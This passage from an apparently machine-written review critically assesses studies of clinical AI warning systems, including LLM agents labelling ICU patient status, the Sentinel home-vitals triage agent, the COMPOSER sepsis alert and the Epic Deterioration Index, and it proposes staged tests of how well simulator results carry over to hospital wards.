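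Physicians who label cases in hindsight may judge a reasonable decision too harshly because they know that the patient later died. Their labels may also depend on something that nobody could have known at the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the whole stay, it scored 0.99 (where 1 is perfect) at matching the physicians' labels of whether patients were improving, stable or deteriorating. The best agent using the same model scored 0.37 when it saw only the past. Shen and colleagues conclude that current agents are bad at combining evidence over time. That may be right, but they report no scores for doctors who saw only the past, so it is unclear how much of the gap anyone could close.

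For each window, the agents also suggested five actions. The table compares two ways of giving a model the patient's history. "Search" retrieves the five most relevant earlier windows. "Structured memory" keeps recent readings, trends, important events, a running summary and hypotheses about the patient.

| Model | History | Status right | At least one good action suggested | Suggestions flagged as dangerous |
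| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Search | 40% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Structured memory | 46% | 68% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | Search | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Structured memory | 31% | 68% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | Search | 32% | 45% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | Structured memory | 25% | 53% | 12% |

Random guessing among the three statuses would be right 33% of the time. With structured memory, the models suggested more actions that were good and more that were dangerous. According to Shen and colleagues, the agents tend to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full set of treatments before ruling out reasons not to give them.

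The 30% for Gemini is hard to trust because removing any one of the memory's five parts cut the share of dangerous suggestions to 9% or 10%. It is odd that five different changes would have nearly the same effect, and Qwen showed no such drop. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance or an unnoticed difference between the runs may be responsible.

RealICU doesn't score the decision to call for help, and intensive care patients already have staff close by. In a version for general wards, physicians could review each hospital stay and mark when someone should have called for help.

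### An agent that sorts readings from home

Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, did score escalation on real records. They tested Sentinel, an agent that sorts the vital signs that patients with chronic illnesses measure at home. Sentinel uses Claude Opus 4.6 to look up each patient's diagnoses, medicines, notes and earlier readings, then chooses one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue. AnsibleHealth, the company that developed Sentinel, ran and paid for the study. The six clinicians who supplied the reference answers are co-authors affiliated with the company.

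Three of the six clinicians judged each of 500 readings from 340 patients, and the majority answer counted as correct. The researchers left out 33 readings on which all three disagreed. Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies, though with so few cases its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. It assigned a higher level than the majority did for 105 of the 467 remaining readings (22.5%) and a lower one for 38 (8.1%).

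The clinicians' labels were not a very stable standard. Any two clinicians chose the same level about 60% of the time, and a clinician who saw a reading again gave the same answer about 76% of the time. One clinician labelled 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another labelled 16%.

Kim and colleagues also compared Sentinel with individual clinicians. When two clinicians labelled a reading an emergency, the third clinician did the same in 24 of 40 comparisons and Sentinel did in 39. But Sentinel labelled 12% of all readings as emergencies, against 5% for the clinicians' majority, and a reviewer who uses that label more often will match more of the clinicians' emergencies. The 40 comparisons come from only 24 readings. The clinicians typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on each reading, perhaps less than they would spend on a patient in their care.

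To check whether the extra escalations were mistakes, two physicians re-judged the 17 in which Sentinel had gone at least two levels above the majority. No physician re-judged the other 88. After discussion, the two called 11 justified and 6 debatable, meaning the right level lay between the majority's and Sentinel's. This supports Sentinel on the largest disagreements, but the physicians could read its reasoning, which may have persuaded them.

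A set of fixed thresholds caught 102 of the 104 emergencies and urgent cases and raised 148 unnecessary alerts, while Sentinel caught 92 and raised 52. The thresholds caught 10 more patients but raised 96 more unnecessary alerts. If each correct decision earns 1 point and each unnecessary alert loses 1, Sentinel scores higher unless the penalty for a missed escalation is more than about 18 points.

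Sentinel made no decisions about care in this study. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether its alerts would keep patients out of hospital.

### Running silently on live data

In a silent trial, a system runs on live patient data but staff don't see its output. Researchers can test whether the system works when records are late, incomplete or still changing, without affecting anyone's care.

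*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a silent trial of an extension to COMPOSER, the sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate". The extended system raises an alert if COMPOSER's risk score is at least 0.75. The system treats a score between 0.5 and 0.75 as uncertain and uses a language model to search the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. It then raises an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

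The researchers tested both versions on past records from two San Diego emergency departments, then ran them silently in the same departments for six weeks in 2024.

| Version | Test | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct | False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPOSER alone | Past records | 72.9% | 22.6% | 17.8 |
| COMPOSER alone | Silent trial | 70.8% | 25.1% | 16.3 |
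| With language model | Past records | 72.1% | 52.9% | 4.2 |
| With language model | Silent trial | 70.8% | 58.2% | 4.1 |

The results barely changed between past records and live data, which is encouraging because doctors' notes are often unfinished when the system reads them. However, the silent trial included only 139 septic patients, too few to rule out a drop in sensitivity of about ten percentage points. It also took place in the same hospitals, a few months after the past records ended.

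The language model's benefit may be smaller than it appears in the table. For a patient without sepsis, the researchers counted an alert as false only if sepsis was the single likeliest diagnosis. The system can also raise an alert when sepsis ranks second to fifth, so nurses would probably see more false alarms than the study counted. The study also left out patients whose COMPOSER score never passed 0.5, so the reported sensitivity excludes any septic patients among them.

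False alarms are easier to count when alerts are silent, meaning that staff cannot see them. If staff see a correct warning, they may give treatment that prevents the deterioration, and the warning will then look false. Silent alerts can also provide a comparison group. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in which some units received alerts, while for other units the system generated alerts but never sent them. This design lets researchers compare patients who met the same criteria, although the study did not assign patients at random.

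### COMPOSER in live use

The original COMPOSER went live in the two San Diego departments in December 2022, after physicians had reviewed its silent alerts as they appeared and the team had adjusted the algorithm. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

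COMPOSER's sepsis alert goes to a nurse, who can reply that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately. The team chose a threshold at which COMPOSER had caught 80% of sepsis cases in earlier tests, with about 20% of its alerts correct. Even with that many false alerts expected, each nurse got only 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses said they would tell a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without replying.

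Boussina and colleagues report a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths with an alert in use. The actual death rate fell from 10.3% before the alert's launch to 9.5% after it, a relative fall of about 8%. The 17% comes from comparing 9.5% with 11.4%, a statistical model's estimate of the death rate without the alert. Raising the expected rate is reasonable, because the alert was studied from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. The observed fall amounts to about 9 lives, and the reported one to 22. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

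The definition of sepsis could also have affected the result. Patients counted as septic only if doctors ordered a blood culture and gave antibiotics for at least four days. An alert that makes doctors test and treat more people could add milder cases to the group, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but winter infections could also explain the rise. The typical severity of illness was the same in both periods, which counts against the possibility that milder cases were added.

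Treatment also improved. The share of septic patients who got every recommended early step rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, with increases at both hospitals. This makes it more believable that the alert helped. The study didn't examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics, even though most alerts probably concerned them. It also reports deaths for all septic patients together, so we can't tell how many of those for whom COMPOSER abstained died.

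### The Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

The Epic Deterioration Index uses 31 items from the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In July 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of its use at 11 hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, a news item from the researchers' own institution, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. The share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

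Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the system sends an alert to the rapid response team's phones when a score passes 60. Calling the team therefore no longer depends on a ward nurse.

The odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw death rates, and by 18% after adjusting for differences between the patients. Adjustment can only account for differences that appear in the records. The index also uses nursing assessments, so if newly trained nurses recorded more of them, the mix of patients with scores above 60 may have changed.

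Extra visits alone seem unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because every three or four of them would have had to save a life. Teams may also have visited some patients earlier than they otherwise would have. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

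In a comparison on past records by Edelson and colleagues, the index caught fewer deteriorations at its high threshold than NEWS or eCART. A hospital that chose a system only by its accuracy on past records might have rejected this one. Accuracy still matters, since a better score might have saved more patients with the same team and training.

### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

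A before-and-after study can't fully separate an alert's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same period. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used a different comparison at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 on the same index triggered an alert telling the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist.

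A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is probably much like one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second sets off an alert. The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity. They fitted one line to the outcomes of patients below 65 and another to those of patients above it, then measured the gap between the lines at 65. If nothing else changes at that score, the alert is the most likely cause of the gap.

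The main analysis used the 963 patients, out of 9,938, whose scores were within seven points of the alert threshold of 65. The risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 20.1. The difference in deaths was only 0.4 points and could easily be due to chance. The researchers repeated the analysis on scores the hospital had calculated before staff saw any alerts. They found no significant gap at the threshold, as expected if the alerts caused the gap seen later.

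This is better evidence of cause than the before-and-after studies provide, but the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. It also applies only to patients with scores close to 65, not to the sickest.

The two studies of this index treat rapid response calls in opposite ways. Gallo and colleagues count a call as a bad outcome, whereas the 11 hospitals wanted their teams to visit more high-risk patients. At Stanford, the alert had already prompted the patient's own doctor to review the case. That doctor might deal with the problem without calling a team, so fewer calls don't necessarily mean fewer patients deteriorated. A simulation that counts every call as a success, or every call as a failure, would be wrong for either Stanford or the 11 hospitals.

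### What can these studies attribute to the algorithm?

Gallo and colleagues say they measured the effect of the score, the alert and the meeting together. The meeting might have helped just as much if a simpler score had prompted it. To find out what the algorithm adds, a hospital would have to send the same team, with the same training, in response to two different scores.

NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use an early warning system or not. The in-hospital death rate was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Both groups received care over the same period, so seasonal changes or a general improvement in care cannot easily explain the difference. This trial is the strongest evidence here that a warning system can save lives, though it also tests the system and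 the staff's response together.

That system analyses what nurses write in the record. Nurses may check a patient more often, or write more, because something worries them, so the system can pick up their concern before the vital signs change much. A simulated series of vital signs doesn't reflect that concern, so researchers who tested the system on one would have learned almost nothing about it.

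A person can also screen the alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme in which nurses working remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients and then contacted rapid response teams. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than in a comparison group. The remote nurses were part of the intervention, so a hospital that bought the same model but sent its alerts straight to busy ward staff couldn't expect the same benefit.

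### When hospitals silence the alerts

Hospitals limit alerts with rules that a simple accuracy test leaves out. According to Pennic, the 11 hospitals block a notification if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. DIHI, an innovation institute at Duke University, describes a similar system that silences a patient's alerts for six hours after each page. COMPOSER stays silent for eight hours if the nurse replies that no infection is suspected, and for 12 hours after either of the other replies.

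These rules spare staff from repeated calls about a patient they have just seen, but they can also hide a second deterioration. Suppose the example patient sets off an alert at 2 pm. The team gives fluid, the blood pressure recovers and they leave. At 4 pm the bleeding gets worse. Under a six-hour rule, the system can't call again until 8 pm, however high the score. In effect it abstains, and ward staff get no notice of this. Routine observations should still catch the change, but only if a nurse takes them in time.

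COMPOSER's alert also depends on a nurse opening the patient's chart, and it does not appear if the chart stays closed.

Simulation is well suited to testing rules that silence further alerts for a set time after the first. Researchers could replay the same patient with a silence of one, three or six hours and count missed second deteriorations and repeated calls. They could also test an exception that allows a new alert if the score rises sharply. The researchers at the 11 hospitals are now studying rapidly rising scores, but as a way to warn staff earlier.

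### How could researchers measure transfer?

None of these studies measures how well a result from a responsive simulator carries over to a ward. The papers on COMPOSER and on Stanford's alert describe tests on past records and silent running, but no simulation in which patients or clinicians respond. The paper on Asclepius reports simulated shifts but no use in a hospital. Testing a system both in a responsive simulator and on a ward appears to be rare, judging by the systematic review of emergency medicine systems.

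To measure transfer, researchers would have to follow one system through a series of tests and write down what they expect before each one:

1. **Simulate a particular ward.** Predict how many deteriorating patients the system will miss, how many unnecessary calls it will make per shift, how soon staff will arrive and how much patients will benefit.
2. **Replay past records from that ward.** Have senior physicians mark in hindsight when someone should have called. If the system misses many more patients than it did in the simulator, the simulated patients or their records are probably too easy.
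3. **Run the system silently.** Any further loss of accuracy is likely to come from late, missing or changing data.
4. **Bring the ward's own staff into a simulated room.** Give them the system's alerts while they look after several patients, and measure how long they take to respond.
5. **Turn the alerts on in randomly chosen units.** In the other units, let NEWS2 summon the same team, so that the comparison isolates what the algorithm adds.
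6. **Compare each result with the prediction.** A large error at one step shows which part of the simulation needs work.

A hospital could check the alerts and the staff's response by itself, because most of these checks don't need many patients. A silent trial with 139 septic patients, for example, can estimate sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. Measuring an effect on deaths requires far more patients. To reliably detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 patients in each group, and more if they randomised whole units. A hospital would therefore probably need partners to establish whether the system saves lives.

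Systems that choose treatments need a different approach, because a silent trial can test only their first decision. Suppose a policy would have given the example patient a vasopressor, but the doctor gave fluid. The next blood pressure reflects the fluid, so researchers can't tell from it whether the vasopressor would have worked. They could instead let the policy recommend doses that a doctor must approve. Before each approved dose was given, the simulator would predict the patient's next readings, which researchers would then compare with the real ones. This would test the simulated physiology directly, though only for doses that a doctor was willing to give.
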